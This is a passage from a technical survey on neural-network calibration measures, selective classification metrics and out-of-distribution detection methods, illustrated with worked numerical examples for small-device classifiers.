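A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated network would have every point on the diagonal. Both points in the example lie below it, so the network is overconfident, which the ECE alone would not show. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few answers. For high-risk uses, they also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 in the example.

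Calibration lets an engineer work out a confidence threshold from the penalties for each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for passing the input to a person. The device should then answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%, which means a confidence above 0.9 if the network is calibrated. The network in the example would answer the 60 inputs with confidence 0.95 and get 9 wrong, for a total penalty of 90, compared with 60 for passing them all on. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) show that a user who trusts miscalibrated probabilities in this way never loses more than twice the ECE on average, if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They also warn that calibration is an average over everyone, so a network can be calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident about a small group of patients.

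A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The network in the example is right on 75 of 100 answers. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.75, its ECE would be zero, but an engineer could not use the confidence to find the 25 mistakes. The failure AUROC measures how often a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 66% with the original confidences and 50% with the constant ones. Lowering 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.65 to 0.60 would also bring the ECE to zero, but the failure AUROC would stay at 66% because the answers would keep the same order.

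The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) reflect both properties. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each class's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. In the pet app with logits 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.936 for dog, 0.047 for cat and 0.017 for rabbit. If the animal is a dog, the Brier score is about 0.007 and the NLL about 0.07. If it is a cat, the scores are about 1.79 and 3.07. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate it.

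Both are proper scores, which means a network gets the best expected result by stating the true probabilities. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a known way to split any proper score into calibration error and the uncertainty that would remain after perfect recalibration. If the Brier score covers only whether each answer is right, the original network scores 0.1795 on the 100 answers, of which 0.007 is calibration error and 0.1725 is remaining uncertainty. The constant network has no calibration error but scores worse, at 0.1875, because its confidence carries no information about individual answers.

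These scores combine accuracy and calibration, so they can hide a change in calibration. A compressed network with a worse Brier score may be less accurate, less well calibrated or both. A score can even get worse while accuracy improves. In one network that Guo and colleagues trained, test error fell from 29% to 27% over a period when NLL got worse. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, cite many studies in which networks trained to minimise such scores were still miscalibrated.

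### The trouble with bins

ECE, as usually computed, depends on how the answers are binned. If a bin holds 50 answers that are overconfident by 0.1 and 50 that are underconfident by 0.1, the errors cancel and the bin appears perfectly calibrated. Narrower bins reduce this problem but hold fewer answers, so chance affects each bin's measured accuracy more. If a perfectly calibrated network has 100 answers at confidence 0.8 in a bin, the measured accuracy will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.03, and ECE counts that difference as error.

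*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) adds that modern networks tend to give high confidence, so most answers fall into the few highest-confidence bins. One remedy is to give each bin the same number of answers. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that with such bins, the ranking of several calibration methods depended much less on the number of bins.

Gopalan and Hu give an extreme example of how the number of bins can change the result. A model predicts the probability of an event for two equally common kinds of input. The event always happens for the first kind and never for the second, but the model predicts 0.5 for both, so it is perfectly calibrated. If its predictions improve slightly, to 0.501 for the first kind and 0.499 for the second, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. The binned ECE is still 0 with an odd number of equal bins, because both predictions fall into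 the middle bin, but it is almost 0.5 with an even number, because they fall into different bins.

Real tests are often less sensitive to the number of bins. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) varied the number from 20 to 50 and found that ECE changed only slightly for most methods and their ranking stayed the same. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so these tests probably had far more predictions per bin than an ordinary classification test. Reporting ECE for several bin counts is safer when the test set is small.

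Replacing bins with another method cannot solve the problem completely. If nearly every answer has its own confidence value, most values have only one observed outcome. An event that happens half the time at every confidence near 0.5 then looks the same as one whose true frequency jumps between 0% and 100% from one value to the next, although the model is calibrated in the first case and badly miscalibrated in the second.

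Chatterjee and Barber (2026) make this result precise for the squared form of ECE in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. For any estimation method and sample size, some data sources make the average estimate wrong by c(1 − c)/2, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it, where c is any probability in the interior of the model's output range. For c = 0.5 this error is 0.125, which corresponds to a typical calibration gap of about 0.35. An estimate can still become accurate for any one model with enough data, but nobody can guarantee in advance how much is enough without an assumption, such as that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

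Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, which needs no bins. It sorts the answers by stated probability and compares neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (Y_i − Z_i)(Y_(i+1) − Z_(i+1)),

where Z is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For confidence, the event is that the answer is right. In a calibrated model, the differences Y − Z average out to zero and so do the products. Among answers with confidence near 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, the differences average −0.10, so the products average about 0.01, which is the squared gap. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE. It can fall well below it if the calibration gap swings wildly between neighbouring confidence values, which Chatterjee and Barber consider unusual for standard classifiers.

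V-ECE, from Berta and colleagues, trains a second model on part of the test data to correct the stated probabilities. On the rest of the data, it uses the correction only to judge whether each confidence is too high or too low. It counts confidence minus outcome for those judged too high, and outcome minus confidence for those judged too low. In the example with 100 answers, correct judgements would give 0.10 for the 60 confident answers and 0.05 for the other 40, or 0.08 overall. Wrong judgements reduce the total, so on average the result cannot exceed the true error. The method also reports overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

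Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on partly artificial tasks for which they knew the true calibration error. It was among the most accurate of 17 estimators on two-class tasks and the most accurate of 5 on tasks with more classes. V-ECE and rankECE both tend to underestimate the error, so a high value is good evidence of miscalibration, but a low value is weaker evidence of good calibration.

### Scoring the whole system

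Users usually care more about whether the device withholds a wrong answer than about why the answer is wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should therefore test how many wrong answers get through, whatever the cause. They point out that the usual OOD test rewards a detector for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. If the pet app mistakes a blurred cat for a rabbit, withholding the answer helps the user, but the test counts it as a false alarm.

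They also criticise using failure AUROC alone. Some methods change the classifier itself, and a method that makes the classifier less accurate may add mistakes that are easy to detect. Its failure AUROC can then rise even though more wrong answers reach the user.

Their preferred test uses a risk-coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. If the network with 100 answers gives them all, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 25%. If it gives only the 60 with confidence 0.95, coverage falls to 60% and risk to 15%. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so a more accurate classifier or a better ranking of answers by confidence can reduce it.

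Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the published methods they tested beat softmax confidence on all four. Methods from OOD research did best on images very different from the training data, but that advantage mostly disappeared when the new classes resembled the old ones. Softmax confidence usually did better on changed versions of familiar classes.

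Their study also found a rounding problem that matters for small hardware. Very high confidences such as 0.99999999 can round to exactly 1, which makes it impossible to rank those answers by confidence. For one large image classifier, the failure AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit and 69.3% with 16-bit, although accuracy stayed at 98.76%. The researchers recommend using 64-bit numbers or scaling down the logits before the softmax. Scaling is probably more practical on a small chip.

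Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Jaeger, show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. If the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls only slowly as coverage grows. In one comparison, a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking scored better on AURC because its competitor had made a few very confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

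Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers given by the number of all inputs, including those withheld. At 60% coverage the example has a risk of 9/100, or 9%, instead of 15%. The average over all levels of coverage is called AUGRC, and it follows from accuracy and failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)².

The example network has an AUGRC of 0.095, compared with 0.125 for the network that always gives a confidence of 0.75 and 0.031 for a perfect ranking. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets, so the rankings in Jaeger and colleagues' study may depend partly on their choice of measure.

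Scoring OOD detection separately can still make sense when different problems need different responses. An eye clinic should retake a photograph that shows only an eyelid, but send a clear photograph with ambiguous signs of disease to a specialist. A single failure score would not show whether the software can distinguish the two cases.

### Matching the measure to the question

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that act step by step, also measures how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. On the harder anomalies, different detectors scored best on AUROC, false alarm rate and delay, so a team has to decide which measure matters most before choosing a detector. A moving car may need the quickest detector, while an unattended remote sensor may need the one with the fewest false alarms.

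| Question about the device | Measure | What the answer also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which detector ranks unfamiliar inputs best, before anyone has set a threshold? | AUROC | How closely the test inputs resemble those in the field |
| How many unfamiliar inputs get through if the device may flag 5% of familiar ones? | FPR95, with ID as the positive class | Using the same threshold for every OOD collection |
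| What share of alarms will be real? | Precision at the chosen threshold | How common unfamiliar inputs are in the field |
| Which detector is best if staff can check only the most suspicious inputs? | AUPR-out | A test with a realistic share of OOD inputs |
| Can an engineer treat confidence as a probability when weighing costs? | ECE or V-ECE, with a reliability diagram | Enough labelled inputs from the conditions of use |
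| Which network gives better probabilities overall? | Brier score or NLL | Accuracy as well as calibration |
| How often will the answers that the device gives be wrong? | Selective risk at the planned coverage | The mix of familiar, changed and new inputs |
| Which complete system lets the fewest mistakes through across all thresholds? | AUGRC | The same mix, and correct labels |

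## Why confidence cannot identify every unfamiliar input

Confidence is the detector that adds the least computation on a small device, because the network already calculates it. It works only if unfamiliar inputs get lower confidence than most familiar ones, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that. In one very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far from the training data.

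### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Their other layers mostly compute weighted sums, averages and maximums. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

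Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure in a proof. Take an input x, such as a list of sensor readings, and multiply all its values by a growing number t. The resulting inputs lie on a straight line leading away from zero. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it, and since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one for good. From then on, the logit of class k is

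f_k(tx) = t (v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are the weights and the constant for class k in that region. The gap between the logits of classes j and k is t (v_j − v_k) · x + (a_j − a_k), which grows roughly in proportion to t. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the top class approaches 1.

Suppose a network with two classes computes the logits 1 and 0.5 for an input, which give a confidence of 0.62. If the constants are small enough to ignore, an input ten times farther out in the same direction has logits of 10 and 5 and a confidence of 0.99. The proof covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever break this condition.

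The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum and can't be scaled up indefinitely. Most sensors have a limited range too. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often a real device will be confident about strange inputs. However, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 91% confidence on random noise, so a network can be confident about strange inputs even within the normal range of pixels.

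Temperature scaling, a common way to fix calibration, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. A constant of 10 reduces logits of 10 and 5 to 1 and 0.5, but an input ten times farther out has logits of 100 and 50, which become 10 and 5 and still give a confidence of 0.99. Withholding low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the answers for these distant inputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method based on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. This seems slightly too strong for raw logits, since an engineer could flag any logit far larger than those seen in training. But the usual detectors based on logits treat a large logit as a sign of familiarity.

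Some classifiers do become unsure far from their data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes to the logits by an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance, so far from all the examples every logit is close to zero and all classes get about the same probability. Hein and colleagues prove that each of K probabilities lies within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

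where r is the distance to the nearest training example, γ sets how fast the contributions shrink, and A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With 10 classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of about 2.2. However, the network in this theorem stores every training example, which a microcontroller could rarely afford.

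Hein and colleagues call a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks an important open problem, and propose changes to training instead. One method fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises confidence on them. A stronger version, called ACET, searches near each noise image for the point where confidence is highest and penalises it there. They report that ACET greatly reduced confidence on noise and also reduced it on unrelated photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task. Both methods add work only during training, so the finished network needs no extra memory or computation on the device. But these experimental results do not guarantee low confidence on new kinds of input, and networks trained with the simpler method still gave high confidence close to the noise images.

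### Guarantees that cover only familiar inputs

A network that is well calibrated on familiar inputs can still be highly confident about unfamiliar ones. Suppose the pet app is perfectly calibrated on dogs, cats and rabbits, but 100 of the 1,000 photographs it scored at 0.9 show horses. It gets all 100 wrong because it has no label for horses. It gets 810 of the other 900 right, so its accuracy at this confidence is 81% instead of 90%. If a share u of the inputs at confidence p has no right label and the app is calibrated on the rest, its accuracy on all of them is (1 − u)p. At a confidence of 0.9, accuracy would fall to 45% if half the inputs were unfamiliar.

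Lowering the stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.81 would correct calibration for this mix of pet and horse photographs, but not for a day with a larger share of horses. The engineer cannot learn from pet photographs how confident the network will be on horses, since two networks could give identical confidences to every pet while one gives horses 0.4 and the other 0.95.

Conformal prediction has a stronger guarantee but the same limitation. It returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An engineer takes labelled examples that the network did not train on and scores each as one minus the probability the network gave its right class. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new photograph, the set includes every class whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7 and the app gives probabilities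 of 0.55 for dog, 0.41 for cat and 0.04 for rabbit, the scores are 0.45, 0.59 and 0.96, so the set is {dog, cat}.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the 99 examples and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, though the sets it produces are larger. But the 90% is an average over all inputs, so the sets may miss the right label more often for rabbits than for dogs.

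Fog breaks the assumption, and if foggy photographs tend to have higher scores than the 99 held-out examples, the sets will miss the right label for more than 10% of them. The engineer needs new labels to measure how much more. No set can contain the right label for a horse, because the network has no horse class. If the sets cover exactly 90% of familiar inputs and a tenth of all inputs are horses, total coverage drops to 81%, just as accuracy did in the calibration example. When no class passes the cut-off, the device could treat the empty set as an alarm. But if the network gives a horse a 0.95 probability of being a dog, the set is {dog} and there is no alarm.

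An engineer can also apply the same ranking to a detector's suspicion scores to guarantee, for example, that the detector flags on average no more than 5% of familiar inputs. The ranking cannot guarantee what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector catches, because it included none of them.

### What an algorithm can learn from familiar examples

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, shows that no algorithm can learn to detect all unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, so methods that don't rely on confidence have gaps too.

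Fang and colleagues study an algorithm that learns from labelled examples from a familiar source. It then receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions, and must classify the familiar ones and flag the rest. They consider a collection of situations, each pairing a familiar source with an unfamiliar one. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in every situation. For any chosen closeness, the same number of examples must be enough in all situations.

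If the collection includes every possible situation, detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable, because some familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap. For example, a very blurred photograph might show a cat or a fox. An app that receives many photographs of foxes should flag it, while an app that almost never receives them should answer "cat". Photographs of pets contain no information about how common foxes are, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which rule to follow.

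Detection can be unlearnable even if the sources never overlap. Suppose some dogs look like wolves, but none of them appear in the training photographs. In one situation, the wolf-like animals later shown to the app are dogs, and in another they are wolves. The training photographs could be identical in both situations, so the algorithm would make the same decision in both and be wrong in one. Fang and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many ways a family of classifiers can divide a set of points. Ordinary neural networks have a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough to make classification learnable. A similar theorem holds for AUROC, so the problem does not come from a bad threshold.

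Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. If the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and there are finitely many possible inputs, a rich enough family of classifiers can succeed. With a single familiar class, the family must include nearly every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^1888 possible versions. No real network, least of all a compressed one, can represent nearly every division of that many images.

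A more useful condition applies when there are only finitely many possible familiar sources, such as a company's few fixed training datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single available classifier performs almost as well as possible on both that source and every unfamiliar source that could accompany it. The pet app might meet this condition if the only other photographs it received were of vehicles. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can be learnable for far-OOD images, which clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style, but that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

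*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives more optimistic results for a weaker requirement, in which the number of examples needed may differ between situations. Detection is still impossible if an engineer knows only that the sources do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But it becomes possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart.

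The method accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. No unfamiliar input can be that close, so the method's only mistakes are rejecting familiar inputs, which it does less often as the examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum width, a fixed number of examples is enough for every source. However, using the method requires knowing τ, and the number of examples needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with the number of input values. A photograph has thousands of these values, so comparing raw pixels this way is seldom realistic.

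Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may better separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs in its features, the numbers it computes before its final layer. They also think practical detectors may succeed because real data are easier than the worst cases in the theorems.

### Uncertainty about the label and about the source

Features can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs only if training encourages that separation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it usually doesn't. A network that learns to distinguish dogs, cats and rabbits needs features that differ between those animals. If long legs and a long muzzle are enough to recognise a dog, the network may classify a horse as a dog with high confidence.

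Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the same source as the training data. Confidence measures the first, so it can fail in two ways when used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

| Photograph | Network sure of its label | Network unsure of its label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A clear dog, rightly accepted | A dog and a cat side by side, wrongly flagged |
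| Unfamiliar | A horse with doglike features, wrongly accepted | A toaster that resembles no pet, rightly flagged |

Li and colleagues tested whether ambiguity causes false alarms by using ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label. These images are familiar because they come from the same source as the training data, but networks assigned them much lower confidence than other ImageNet images. Confidence and similar scores achieved an AUROC of only about 60% when used to separate the ambiguous images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes chosen not to overlap with the original 1,000.

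*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in networks trained with wrong labels, 93.2% of the mistakes on familiar images had low confidence, and many of these mistakes got scores in the same range as unfamiliar images.

It is just as easy to make a network overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with confidences that fully overlapped those for real trucks. In large networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on logits did about as well as guessing at detecting pictures of striped textures.

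Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning it accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images. Other scores based on logits also averaged more than 60%. The smallest network, ResNet-18, accepted 83.2% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, and the much larger ViT-G/14 DINOv2 accepted 56.2%.

A language test was less convincing. A network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of inputs from SNLI, a collection built from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so each input has a right answer. Under the narrower definition of OOD that most benchmarks use, accepting these inputs is correct.

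### How much the features contain

Li and colleagues also tested detectors that use features directly. They trained one network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely. A standard distance score, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average of each class, had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

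For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues built a linear classifier, which they call an oracle. It learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it has information that a real detector lacks. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder unfamiliar collections. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features.

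A linear classifier's error may not be irreducible, since a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features. Earlier layers may also hold information that the last features lack. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) used features from an early layer to detect rulers in skin photographs, because previous work had found such objects easiest to detect there.

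Much of the remaining problem is choosing which features a detector should use. Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from a particular unfamiliar collection, and the AUROC of the distance score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer could not choose them without knowing what kinds of unfamiliar inputs the device would receive.

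*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Every combination of 8 networks and 21 detectors had an FPR95 of at least 51%. When a detector that compares images with written labels received the names of the unfamiliar classes, its FPR95 fell to 6.0%. That network's features were therefore good enough, but the detector had lacked the names of the classes to look for. A factory that knows which foreign objects can land on its conveyor belt could supply those names, but nobody could list everything a car might encounter on a public road.

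Poor results can also come from a badly built test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes a document detector with an AUROC of 32.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class had been part of the training data, so the detector correctly classified it as familiar. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

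Balachandran largely supports the argument of Li and colleagues. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, while detectors without labels did worse. The signal needed to separate the inputs was usually present, but detectors that had seen only familiar data could not fully use it.

### Why the usual remedies have limits

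Deep ensembles and similar methods measure disagreement between several plausible networks. Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With unlimited photographs of dogs, cats and rabbits, all the networks could agree completely, so disagreement would not reveal that a horse was unfamiliar. In their experiment with an approximate method of this kind, detection got worse as the amount of familiar data grew. Ensembles can still be useful, especially when training data are scarce, but using five networks may not make new classes much easier to detect.

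Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it sees examples from an extra collection of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on familiar inputs, and by more than 10% on changed versions of familiar classes. For a device that often works in fog or bad light, the lost accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

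An engineer could instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class works best when the engineer can collect examples similar to the inputs the device will receive. Uber's car had a label for unknown objects, but the Tempe crash showed that such a label is useful only if the system responds to it sensibly.

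Bigger networks and more varied training data generally improve detection. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks and found that detection mostly improved with ImageNet accuracy, though results varied more among the most accurate networks. Some of the best networks had seen images from the supposedly unfamiliar classes during pretraining. On ImageNet-OOD, ViT-G/14 DINOv2 still had an oracle error of over 5 percentage points of AUROC.

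*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds that some training methods designed to maximise accuracy can make detection worse, because they compress the features and increase the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Neither finding helps an engineer much if the device only has room for a small network, but a small network with slightly lower accuracy is not necessarily worse at detection.

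Generative models instead estimate how likely the familiar source is to produce an input, but an unlikely input can still come from that source. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breeds then assigns a typical dog about one-hundredth the likelihood of a typical cat, even though both are familiar.

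They also give an example in which a more accurate model of familiar data is a worse detector. Each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar curve perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same unfamiliarity score, although −2 almost certainly comes from the familiar source. Its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far below zero gives larger values higher scores and reaches 92%, the best possible result.

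Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, agree that low likelihood is a poor sign of unfamiliarity. They defend the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely an input is under an unfamiliar source with how likely it is under the familiar one. In the bell-curve example, this ratio gives the best possible ranking. But an engineer needs a stand-in for the unfamiliar source, and one that resembles the wrong inputs may not help.

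### The case for imperfect detectors

Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source. Other researchers think this is the wrong goal. Jaeger and colleagues argue for judging a monitor by the wrong answers it discards, as does *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, which also reports that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety.

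If the goal is to catch wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs, some of confidence's failures look more acceptable. An ambiguous photograph of a dog and a cat is familiar, but withholding an uncertain answer may still be sensible. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, who built ImageNet-OOD, note that complex detectors do no better than softmax confidence, and sometimes worse, at finding wrong answers when the inputs include changed conditions as well as new classes. Confidently labelling a horse as a cat or a dog is still a failure under both goals.

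Anthony and Kamnitsas compared softmax confidence with a feature-based distance score on two tasks, detecting unfamiliar medical images and finding wrong diagnoses. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on 478 images that had these additions. Each test image still had a correct diagnosis. Confidence detected the additions with an AUROC of only 49% to 56%, while the distance score reached 73% to 77%. Confidence was better at finding wrong diagnoses, with an AUROC of 62% to 66%, compared with 52% to 62% for the distance score.

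They also removed the ruler or annotation from a copy of each image and found that these additions sometimes increased confidence. Some diagnoses were correct only because of the addition. Such an answer could pass a confidence check, and a test of failure detection would count that as a success, although the same network might fail at a clinic that uses rulers differently.

Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both scores. In their test, removing images with unusual features and then low-confidence answers gave the most trustworthy results but also withheld more answers. As in the Thai clinics, each withheld answer can mean more work for staff and another trip for a patient, so a clinic would have to decide how many it can handle.

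*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that detectors are better suited to finding subtle changes in conditions that reduce accuracy than to recognizing new classes. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, using detectors this way cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. That figure comes from a cost model rather than from patients in a clinic, so a hospital with different costs might save less.

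A detector that makes many mistakes on single inputs can still give useful information about a large group of them. Suppose a detector flags 5% of normal images and 60% of foggy ones. If it flags 16% of all the images from one day, about 20% of that day's images were probably foggy, since 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. If the network is right on 90% of normal images and 30% of foggy ones, its accuracy that day was about 78%.

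*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) develops this idea with a tree of possible events and their probabilities. Its accuracy estimates were off by 2 to 10 percentage points on average across five benchmarks. Such estimates could help an unattended device that has no labels to measure its accuracy. But the calculation depends on knowing how often the detector flags each kind of image, and a new kind of change could make those rates wrong.

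Safety engineers treat out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as one safeguard among several. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies vision systems for landing aircraft, notes that authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency stress the need for OOD monitoring. It also notes that researchers define OOD in different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes OOD detection as only one part of monitoring an autonomous system. An aircraft can carry other instruments to check a doubtful image, but a cheap sensor with a single small network may have no other way to check its input.

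## Benchmark experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can use a network's class scores, its features, or its response to a slightly altered input. Some add almost no computation, while others need extra passes through the network or stored training examples. Researchers have compared dozens of detectors on standard image collections, and the best choice depends heavily on the images and the network.

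### How the main detectors work

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), scores each input as one minus the confidence. It requires a single forward pass (one run from input to logits).

ODIN, from 2017, also uses confidence, but first tries to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It divides the logits by a temperature T, works out how the top probability depends on each pixel, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

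x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p(x; T)),

where p is the top probability and ε is the size of the shift. The network then runs again on x′. The shift tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. To compute the gradient ∇ₓ, the device has to work backwards through the network and keep the outputs of intermediate layers in memory until it has finished.

The energy score leaves out the softmax, which discards the overall level of the logits:

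E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)),

where f_k is the logit of class k. The logits 5, 2 and 1 have an energy of about −5.1 and the logits −5, −8 and −9 one of about 4.9, so the second input looks much more suspicious, although the confidence is 0.94 in both cases. This also takes one forward pass.

Other detectors look at the features. For the Mahalanobis distance, an engineer first computes the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The distance to class c is

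d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

where φ(x) stands for the input's features, and the suspicion score is the smallest of these distances. Dividing by the variance makes a deviation count for more in a feature that normally varies little. If two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, being 2 away from the average adds 1 to the distance in the first feature and 16 in the second. The device needs one pass plus the stored averages and matrix.

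A nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) stores the features of training examples and measures the distance from a new input to the k-th closest one. It makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but the device has to hold and search the stored features. Zhang and colleagues warn that these features can also expose private data to an attacker.

Activation shaping changes the network's internal values before computing a score. ReAct caps every feature at a limit c, replacing φ_i with min(φ_i, c), and then usually computes the energy. With a limit of 2, the features 0.5, 1.2 and 9 become 0.5, 1.2 and 2. The idea is that unfamiliar inputs often produce a few extremely large values, which can raise a logit on their own. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. In one version, the activations 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 4, 4, 0 and 0, which keeps their total at 8.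 Both methods need one pass through the network and a setting that an engineer must choose.

Outlier exposure works through the training loss, whose second part penalises confident answers on unfamiliar images:

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′)],

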